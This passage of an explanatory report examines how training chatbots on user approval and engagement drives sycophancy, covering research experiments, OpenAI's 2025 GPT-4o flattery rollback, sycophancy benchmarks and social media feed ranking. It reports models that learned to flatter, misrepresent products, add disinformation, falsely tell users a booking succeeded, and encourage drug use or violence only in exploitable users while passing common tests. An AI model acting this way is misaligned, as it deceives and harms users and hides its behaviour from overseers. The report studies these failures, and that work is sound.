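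For each source, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated buyers, voters or readers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, wrote down their thoughts about both messages and chose one. In the first method, rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou trained the model to imitate the message the majority chose. In the second, text feedback, they also trained it to predict each audience member's thoughts. They used 1,024 sources per task for training and another 1,024 for testing.

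A separate model, GPT-4o, then checked the test messages for harmful behaviour. The table shows the results in percent. "Wins" are the share of choices a trained model won against its untrained version, so 50% means no improvement.

| Job and measure | Qwen untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
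| Sales: wins | 50 | 50.1 | 50.5 | 50 | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: wins | 50 | 52.4 | 53.0 | 50 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Elections: populism | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Social media: wins | 50 | 55.4 | 57.5 | 50 | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
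| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Harmful behaviour rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. The largest relative increase was in Qwen's disinformation on social media, which rose 188.6% with text feedback, from 1.66% of posts (about 17 in 1,024) to 4.79% (about 49). In one example, the news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80.

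Approval and deception did not always increase together. Llama's disinformation on social media fell from 7.78% to 5.53% with text feedback, although its posts became more popular. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by as much as 57%, although its pitches hardly sold better.

The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look clearer than it was by pairing some results from different models or training methods. It puts a 6.3% increase in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure from Llama with text feedback. For elections, the 4.9% gain in votes comes from Llama, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation comes from Qwen. The social media figures come from a single model and method.

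Deception also seems to explain only part of the models' success. GPT-4o flagged 2.6% of Llama's sales pitches as deceptive after text feedback. Even if all of those pitches won only by misleading the buyer, they would account for less than half of the 5.9-point gain. A seller could have discarded them and kept most of its advantage, so in this experiment fixing the fault would have lost little revenue (*C* in the earlier inequality). This assumes that GPT-4o caught most of the deception.

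### Simulated audiences and model judges

The simulated audience consisted of characters with short biographies, among them Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Again, the models became more persuasive, and populism and misrepresentation rose by an average of 19% and 18%, respectively. But disinformation in elections did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. On social media, disinformation rose in only one of the four combinations of model and training method. The results for disinformation therefore depend heavily on who is in the simulated audience.

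El and Zou also showed real people pairs of sales pitches for 49 products, one written by Llama before training and one after training with text feedback. People picked the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in simulation. This is good evidence that the gain in persuasiveness carries over to people, though the 925 choices came from only 38 participants and El and Zou treated them as independent. They did not test whether real buyers would reward deception, and they acknowledge that real users might know more than simulated ones and penalise invented claims.

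The model judge used broad definitions. It counted any number that did not appear in the source as disinformation, which would include a true figure from the training data of the model being judged, and it identified populism by charged phrases such as "take back". People checked 20 of its labels for each measure and mostly agreed with them, but 20 labels are too few to detect an error rate of one or two percent, and several of the increases are smaller than that. El and Zou also averaged three runs of the judge, which reduces noise in the judging but doesn't show how much the results would vary if they retrained the models.

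In the experiment, each model's messages competed with one another for the audience's approval, and there were no rival companies. The experiment therefore tests what training on approval does to a model, but not whether having more competitors makes a company train this way.

### Why flattering advice gets better ratings

The experiments most relevant to flattery, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* by Myra Cheng and colleagues, used real people. The paper was a preprint in October 2025, and *Science* published it in March 2026 with a third experiment and a total of 2,405 participants, all in the United States.

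In two of the experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they are in the wrong. Forum users had judged that the original poster was. Each participant read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had told one version of the chatbot to treat the person's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

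People who received the flattering replies felt more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the live chats. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75% of those who read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read the flattering one. Telling people the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgment.

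The same people rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they also rated their likelihood of using the chatbot again for similar questions 13% higher, or 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers therefore have little incentive to reduce sycophancy.

A developer that compared these two chatbots would see better ratings and probably more return visits for the flattering one. It would not see that a user did not apologize after a dispute. Part of that harm falls on the other person, who may never have used the chatbot and so leaves no rating. A developer could measure the harm by asking users later how the conflict ended, but that takes longer and costs more than counting thumbs-up.

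However, the experiment probably overstates what a company would lose by fixing the problem. Cheng and colleagues told the critical chatbot to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few companies would release that version. A realistic alternative would agree with users when they were right and correct them tactfully when they were wrong. People might like it nearly as much as the flattering one. The researchers did not include a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement.

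### From exploiting some users to agreeing with all of them

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in four settings, including therapy and travel booking. In the booking setting, the booking tool failed and users gave poor ratings if the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In the therapy setting, it learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted it to.

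The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users exploitable and gave the rest sensible preferences. The model learned to recognise the 2% from their descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them. Common tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change. Mixing safety examples into the training data helped little, even when they made up three quarters of it. A filter that removed harmful conversations worked better and stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

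Williams and colleagues wrote the rules for how their simulated users would reward bad advice. They showed that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such users, but their experiment can't be used to estimate how many real users are like them. They also gave the model clues about which users were exploitable, whereas real users don't usually say that they want to hear they did nothing wrong.

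*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) reported what happens without such clues. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in conversations with simulated users and rewarded it according to how the users felt at the end. They varied the share of users who privately wanted validation, from 0 to 50%. They then gave the trained models 1,000 posts from the same kind of Reddit forum, half by people the forum had found at fault.

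The untrained model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. That figure stayed at 34 to 36% when the training users included no validation seekers, and rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10 percentage points of validation seekers among them. The increase was almost as large for posters who explicitly asked the model to say if they were wrong (11 points) as for those who did not (13 points).

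The model did not become worse at telling who was at fault. Zhang and colleagues separated the two possibilities with signal detection theory, which uses the rate *H* at which the model sides with blameless posters and the rate *F* at which it sides with at-fault ones. If *z* converts a rate into its position on a normal curve, then

*d′ = z(H) − z(F)* and *c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]*

where *d′* measures how well the model tells the two groups apart and *c* measures how reluctant it is to side with anyone. The untrained model had *H* at 61% and *F* at 34%. When validation seekers made up half of the users, *c* fell by about 0.46 and *d′* rose slightly, by 0.12. This corresponds to siding with about 79% of blameless posters and 49% of at-fault ones. The model had become readier to agree with everyone.

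When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the model did target the users who wanted validation, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. It sided with at least 96% of them, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with most other users. So which users are harmed depends on what a model can learn about them. If it can't tell users apart, a minority who want validation can make the advice worse for people who want the truth. A company that stores more information about each user could instead confine the flattery to those who reward it, and an average over all users would hardly show it.

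These results still come from simulated users and small models. Zhang and colleagues also tested models that other teams had trained for empathy and released. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, five of the six usable models sided with them more often than the models they were built from did. Those models differed in other ways too, so the user mix may not be the cause.

### Training on a later benefit

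If immediate approval is a poor target, a developer could ask for a rating later. *RLHS* (2025) tried this with Llama-3-8B, training one version on immediate feedback and another on feedback given with some knowledge of the outcome. Human participants talked to one of the two versions, decided whether to buy a product and rated the conversation. They rated it again after learning more about the consequences of their decision. The version trained on immediate feedback had slightly higher first ratings, but the version trained with hindsight had higher second ratings. A developer who chose between them by the first rating would have released the version that people later rated lower.

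A study by Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, suggests that return visits are not a better training target than a thumbs-up, even though they are a longer-term measure. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict 39 things a user might do after an answer, such as agreeing, gaining an insight or returning within a few days. At each turn of a simulated conversation, they generated several answers and chose the one with the best predicted outcome. A separate model then estimated whether the user would come back.

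Choosing answers by predicted return visits worked poorly, because one answer rarely has much effect on whether someone returns days later. Choosing them by a mixture of 26 signals raised estimated retention more than twice as much. Choosing only by whether the user would agree with the answer achieved 95% of that gain. Selecting for agreement and similar signals also made users write shorter messages and show fewer signs of distress. Zhu and colleagues attribute the reduced distress to users disclosing less rather than feeling better.

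This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing that a company trying to retain users would end up with a sycophantic model, even without intending to, because agreement is much easier to predict from one answer than a return visit is. The retention figures come from simulated users, but where both the model that produced them and Slingshot's live experiments found a significant change, the direction matched in 86% of comparisons.

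Slingshot trained on the mixture, which rewards signs of progress in therapy as well as agreement, and did not deploy the version that rewarded only agreement. It reports that a live A/B test found better retention and more of those signs. This suggests that a company can raise retention without relying on agreement alone. However, the company was studying its own product, and it did not measure whether users' depression improved. Zhu and colleagues explain that symptom surveys burden users and many people drop out, while the system logs return visits automatically. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask theory, we would expect the easier measure to get more attention.

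### Whether people would favour agreement anyway

One objection is that none of this requires a profit motive. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters often prefer agreeable answers, and participants in the flattery experiments rated the flattering replies higher although they had no stake in any AI company. A university that trained a chatbot on such ratings would probably make it sycophantic too. On this view, sycophancy comes from human preferences, and companies are involved only because they train most chatbots.

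The objection is right that the bias starts in the ratings, and the experiments give no reason to expect that sycophancy would disappear without a market. But Shapira and colleagues showed that how much of the bias reaches the finished model depends on the reward and on how strongly it is optimised, both of which the developer chooses.

Commercial pressure can lead a developer to replace paid annotators with its own users, whose feedback is free and continuous. This feedback is also easier to exploit. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. Users reveal a great deal about themselves in conversation, so a model can learn to exploit weaknesses that only some of them have. Using paid annotators doesn't fully solve the problem, because *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference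 Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can bias them all in the same direction. Checking whether annotators agree with each other would not reveal this bias.

Commercial pressure can also affect how hard a company optimises. In the Slingshot simulations, the estimated gain in retention rose from 1.0 percentage point when the system chose between two answers to 3.7 points when it chose among 64, with no sign of levelling off. Slingshot's mix of signals includes some meant to limit the harm, but a company that rewarded agreement alone would have the same reason to keep adding candidate answers, and each increase would select more strongly for agreement.

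So markets seem to amplify sycophancy more than they create it. Measuring the amplification would require comparing developers who use similar raters but depend on return visits to different degrees, and none of these experiments does that. Another test is whether the flattery returns after a developer has removed it. If biased ratings were the whole cause, correcting the reward should keep it from returning.

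## How ChatGPT's flattery was fixed and what followed

ChatGPT is a useful case for checking whether flattery returns, because OpenAI withdrew a flattering update in April 2025 and has replaced the default model several times since. OpenAI publicly explained the April failure twice. The evidence for several of its later decisions is less certain, because it comes from employees and internal memos that journalists quoted.

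### The April 2025 update

The most detailed outside account is *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial because researchers had until then cared about how impressive a demonstration was. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

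That month, engineers made many versions of an update to GPT-4o, the default model, and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

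Suppose, for example, that the main reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, and three new changes each favour the flattering answer by 0.4 points. The honest answer still scores higher with any one or two of the changes, but with all three the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. A developer that tested the changes separately would have missed this.

OpenAI's automated tests of the combined model generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of one candidate, which the company called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

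OpenAI said that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. But three employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the discussion took place outside that testing.

OpenAI released HH because of the positive signals from users, despite its testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call". The decision fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, but the two explanations are connected. OpenAI had tracked return visits since 2023, and it could have built a sycophancy test earlier, since its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

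OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users complained at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot answered that it "has potential". Fortune reported that the chatbot encouraged a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

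In the earlier inequality, the damage to OpenAI's reputation, *R*, had come to outweigh whatever the company gained from more frequent visits. The A/B test could not have predicted this because it measured whether people liked and used the chatbot, not what they would say about it in public.

### What the company promised

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the two accounts, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It also promised to let users choose from several personalities. In the second account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, let interested users try some models early, and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch even when A/B results looked good.

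The promise to block launches is the more useful of these, because it addresses the decision that went wrong. Long-term satisfaction is a better aim than an immediate thumbs-up, but a company that measured it by return visits could end up with flattery again, as Slingshot's simulations suggested.

The repair was also incomplete. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries report was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too flattering, and GG was one of them. The company kept GG because going back further would have lost its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Fixing flattery can therefore mean losing unrelated improvements that came in the same update, even if the flattery itself earns nothing.

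GG, a version of GPT-4o, was ChatGPT's default model again, and GPT-4o remained the default until August. OpenAI had removed the most obvious flattery in response to public ridicule, but a milder form remained. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though these cases don't show how often the chatbot's flattery was the cause. By November 2025, families had filed five wrongful-death lawsuits. Their claims about what caused the deaths are allegations.

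OpenAI also had reason to doubt that more use meant more benefit. It had worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a month-long study of 981 people, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may simply use chatbots more, but even then OpenAI could not use return visits alone to tell them from people the product was helping.

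An A/B test can also miss a serious harm that affects few people. After August, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be 70 people in a test group of 100,000, too few to change an average noticeably, but about 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 ChatGPT's default model. It was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it could not recognise harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

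A separate comparison by Kirgis and colleagues also suggests a real improvement. They had a language model play users in 20-turn conversations, many about high-risk situations, and scored the intensity of overt praise or sycophancy in each reply, with a maximum score of 3. Klem and Peters (2026) report in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* that the average in the ChatGPT app was 1.66 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for GPT-5. Through the API, the interface that lets other software use a model, the averages were 1.98 and 0.77, respectively.

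OpenAI cut off access to GPT-4o as soon as it launched GPT-5, and Platformer reported a large backlash. Some users told the company that the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI then brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

OpenAI (2026) said it restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". This was the closest the company came to undoing its fix, since it knowingly offered a more flattering model again to paying customers who asked for it. Unlike in April, though, those customers had chosen the model, and everyone else still had GPT-5.

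In mid-October, Altman said the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could again be more like a friend. Users could choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". OpenAI says feedback from people who missed GPT-4o "directly shaped" its next two models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when, by its count, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It did not say whether that figure included free users, who could not choose the model. Some users protested again, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that a few tried to recreate it. This was still possible because other software could continue to use the model through the API, as OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other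 ChatGPT models* explains.

The low figure could mean that few people wanted a flattering chatbot once they had tried an alternative. It could also mean that the newer models had become warm enough to replace GPT-4o. OpenAI's explanation is closer to the second, since the company said it could retire the model because the improvements in personality were "now in place".

### Growth targets, user signals and advertising

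The clearest evidence of commercial pressure after the fix is an internal message from October 2025, which four employees described to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In it, Turley declared a "Code Orange", told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", and said that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

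If the employees' description is accurate, the company's leaders believed that the safer model was hurting the business. That belief matters even if it was wrong, because decisions about a fix depend on how managers expect it to affect the business. The belief is not evidence that anyone asked for more flattery, since a product team could pursue the same 5% with faster answers or better image generation.

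On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in another memo to staff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including advertising, without saying exactly which improvements should come first. The Wall Street Journal later published more of the memo. *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, Tangermann's summary of the Journal's report, says Altman wanted to make "better use of user signals" and to top LM Arena, a public leaderboard on which people choose the better of two models' answers.

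Tangermann takes this to mean that OpenAI would pursue engagement even if its models became more sycophantic, but the quoted words do not go that far. User signals include the thumbs-up ratings that contributed to the April failure, but also reports of mistakes, which a company can use to make a model more accurate. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant as the default model in May 2026, it said the model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in especially difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). We would need to know which signals OpenAI added after December, and how much weight it gave them, to tell whether it had repeated its earlier mistake.

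OpenAI delayed advertising only briefly. It introduced advertisements in its free plan and in Go, a cheaper subscription, a few days before it retired GPT-4o, according to AI News Hub's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026). A subscriber pays the same fee however much they chat, and every answer uses computing power that OpenAI pays for. With advertising, a longer conversation may bring in more money, so OpenAI has a new reason to want people to keep talking. Whether this incentive has affected the models is a separate question.

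OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the New York Times that the company builds ChatGPT to help users reach their goals, and watches whether they return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Whether users return is a reasonable measure of many products, since people who get wrong answers about their taxes, for example, will probably go elsewhere. It is less reliable for personal advice, because people may also return for the flattery, as the experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggested. OpenAI has also taken steps that could reduce use, such as encouraging breaks during long sessions.

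ChatGPT has also come to rely more on what it knows about each user since 2025, and GPT-5.5 Instant uses more of this context than earlier versions did. In its account of the April 2025 failure, OpenAI said that memory had sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. If ChatGPT came to flatter mainly users who wanted flattery, as a model did in simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the public would find this harder to notice than the April 2025 flattery, which almost anyone could reproduce.

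### How flattering ChatGPT is now

Several research groups measured sycophancy in the second half of 2026, and OpenAI's models ranked near the best in some tests and worst in another. Klem and Peters tested four chatbots on 1,000 posts by people a Reddit forum had judged at fault in a dispute. They counted how often replies validated the poster, softened criticism, or accepted the poster's description of events. They also described another 1,000 disputes from both sides and counted how often a chatbot told each side that they were not in the wrong.

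Researchers put the same questions to each model through its consumer app and its API. Across all four measures combined, they found sycophancy in 81.6% of cases in the ChatGPT app and 63.6% through the API. ChatGPT had the highest rate of the four apps. Its app was 29.9 percentage points more likely than the API to accept the user's description of events and 24.2 points more likely to side with both parties, but no more likely to validate the poster.

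An app can add instructions, memory and safety filters to a model, and Klem and Peters could not tell which of these made the difference. Their result still suggests that some of the flattery comes from how a company sets up its product, not only from how it trained the model. It also means outsiders may underestimate the problem, because 96% of the 113 sycophancy studies in a recent review tested models mainly through APIs.

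These percentages don't measure how often the advice was bad, since gentle criticism may be exactly what a person needs. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish sycophancy from kindness in *FIGS*. They had a language model play users who pressed for a particular answer over five messages, and scored each conversation once for yielding or unjustified praise and once for coldness. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra failed on sycophancy in 27.4% of 390 scenarios, close to the lowest rate among the eight models.

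*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a longer test, measuring how often a model eventually asserted a false belief or a stereotype after a simulated user insisted on it for up to 25 turns. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra did so least often of the four commercial models, but it still asserted 65% of the false beliefs. After five turns the figure was 25%, so a short test would have made the model look much more reliable. Both figures include the 2% of questions on which it did not give the correct position at the start.

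The table gives the share of cases in which each model failed.

| Test | OpenAI's model | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Klem and Peters, consumer app | ChatGPT-5.3: 81.6% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 63.8%; DeepSeek-V4-Flash: 60.5%; Gemini 3 Flash: 57.4% |
| Klem and Peters, API | ChatGPT-5.3: 63.6% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 45.4%; DeepSeek-V4-Flash: 68.3%; Gemini 3 Flash: 47.1% |
| Pulipaka and colleagues, yielding or unjustified praise | GPT-6-Astra: 27.4% | Grok 4.6: 26.2%; DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 42.3%; GLM 5.3: 55.1%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 64.4% |
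| Tang and colleagues, false beliefs | GPT-5.6 Terra: 65% | Claude Sonnet 5: 74%; DeepSeek V4 Pro: 92%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 97% |
| Tang and colleagues, stereotypes | GPT-5.6 Terra: 20% | Claude Sonnet 5: 21%; DeepSeek V4 Pro: 55%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 62% |

Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the conversations in the tests by Tang and colleagues, which may have affected its score. The groups tested different models, so the table can't rank companies. Google's models did worst in three rows, yet *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash reversed its stance on only 5.3% of topics, the lowest rate of 17 models. Klem and Peters mention two earlier tests that ranked the same models in opposite orders. These tests measure different kinds of sycophancy, and a developer can reduce one kind without changing the others.

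Pulipaka and colleagues also tested how easily a developer could reduce the remaining sycophancy. When they instructed GPT-6-Astra to prioritise accuracy, its sycophancy failures fell from 27.4% to 3.1%, but its rate of cold replies, measured in separate scenarios, rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. Users had made a similar complaint about GPT-5. A third set of instructions, asking for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, reduced sycophancy to 8.2% without making the model colder.

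The researchers had tuned those instructions using their own scoring rules, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. But a company could try this fix in an afternoon, without retraining anything. If OpenAI leaves some flattery in ChatGPT, a lack of methods is unlikely to be the whole reason. The test does not show whether users would come back less often, which a company would want to know before adopting the fix.

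### Whether the flattery came back

On this evidence, the extreme flattery of April 2025 has not returned to ChatGPT's default model, even after attention moved elsewhere. GPT-5 was much less prone to overt praise than GPT-4o, and the later OpenAI models did relatively well when simulated users pressed them to abandon a correct answer.

The pressure continued, and OpenAI gave in to some of it. It brought GPT-4o back for subscribers, made later models warmer at users' request, and reportedly set a growth target while telling staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. The third set of instructions in the FIGS tests suggests that warmth is not the same as flattery. But Klem and Peters cite experiments in which training models to be warmer also made them more sycophantic, so a developer that makes a model warmer needs to check whether it has also become more sycophantic.

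OpenAI's written rules cannot settle the matter either. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for how its models should behave. An earlier version of the spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released HH, so the rule did not prevent the failure.

Overall, ChatGPT's flattery was partly fixed, and the fix has lasted under continued pressure. For less obvious kinds of sycophancy, such as accepting a user's one-sided account of a quarrel, public evidence isn't enough to tell whether ChatGPT has become better or worse since GPT-5. The 81.6% rate that Klem and Peters found in the app is high, but they tested one version at one time, so it could reflect a relapse, an improvement or no change. OpenAI could answer the question by running the same test in the app on every default model since GPT-4o and publishing the results,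 along with the weight it gave to users' ratings for each model.

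## What social media feeds show over a longer period

ChatGPT's flattery became a public issue only in 2025, so there has been little time to see whether it returns. Social media companies have ranked posts by predicted engagement for much longer. They can change the ranking without training a new model, so if a company leaves a known fault in its feed, technical difficulty is less likely to be the reason.

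### How one weight reorders a feed

A ranking system estimates how likely a user is to react to each available post in various ways. It multiplies each estimate by a weight that staff have chosen, adds up the results, and shows the posts with the highest totals first. With only two kinds of reaction, the score could be

*score = P(like) + w × P(comment)*

where *P* is the estimated probability of a reaction and *w* is the number of likes that a comment is worth.

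Suppose a friend's holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a comment, while a post attacking a political party has an 8% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a comment. If *w* is 1, the photo scores 0.22 and the attack 0.14, so the photo comes first. If *w* is 5, the photo scores 0.30 and the attack 0.38, so the attack comes first. The two posts tie when *w* is 3. An engineer could restore the original order by editing one number, but the company would probably run an A/B test first to see how the edit affected usage.

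Facebook announced a change of this kind in January 2018, saying its feed would favour posts likely to start conversations among friends and family, which it called "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, so the company was at least willing to announce a change it thought would reduce use. But people also comment when they are angry, as in the example above. After Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal documents in 2021, critics argued that the change had rewarded divisive posts.

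### What engagement ranking amplifies

Outside researchers can test this without a company's documents. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did so for Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they used a browser extension to collect the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose for each participant, along with the latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then described the emotions in each tweet and how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

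Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% of the algorithm's political tweets and 38% of the chronological ones. Participants liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall but did not prefer its political choices, so the ranking did not simply follow their stated preferences.

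Milli and colleagues also ranked the same tweets by what participants said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may have shown people more of their own side's views. Asking users about tweets also costs more than logging their clicks.

The audit measured what people saw and how they felt about it, but not whether it changed their politics. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested that in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* It was one of several studies that academics ran with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US election. The researchers randomly gave some consenting users of each platform a chronological feed for three months and left the others with the usual one.

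People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. The researchers found no significant change in polarisation or political knowledge. In a companion experiment, removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds did not measurably change polarisation either.

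These results weaken the claim that engagement ranking polarises people, at least over three months. They can't rule out slower effects, or effects that appear only when everyone's feed changes and publishers start to write differently. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the feed used for comparison differed somewhat from Facebook's usual one.

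The fall in use may matter more than the finding on polarisation to a company deciding whether to change its feed. The experiments on flattery did not measure *C*, the revenue a company loses by making a fix. Here, people used the product less, and a company that sells advertising earns less when they do. However, a chronological feed is a drastic change, and lowering one weight might cost far less.

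### Meta's settlement

In August 2026, Meta agreed to limit teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram, and to tighten the limits further if its rivals did the same. The agreement ended a case brought by 29 states in 2023, eight days after the trial opened in Oakland, California. The states alleged that Meta had designed features to keep children on its platforms and had misled the public about the risks. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company consistently put profits before safety and focused on how often and how long people used its products. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026).

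The states say Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years. Meta's figure of about $18 billion apparently includes a separate agreement with Texas. Even the full $17.1 billion would average $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

A federal judge approved the deal with the 29 states on the day the parties announced it, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Spangler (2026) reported in November that many of the terms take effect only in 2027, in *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta*.

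The main terms give users under 18 a default limit of two hours a day and block them between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta will also mute most notifications during school hours and hide like counts. Messaging is exempt, and China Daily's *Meta to pay $18b to settle states' teen safety lawsuit* (2026) reports that long videos will not count towards the two hours.

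The terms limit how long teenagers can use the feed more than they limit how Meta ranks it. PBS's *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids* explains that teenagers can choose a feed that isn't personalised and turn off autoplay, but neither is the default. Jennifer King of Stanford University told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement does not change infinite scroll. Meta can therefore still show most teenagers the posts most likely to keep them on the feed within the two hours.

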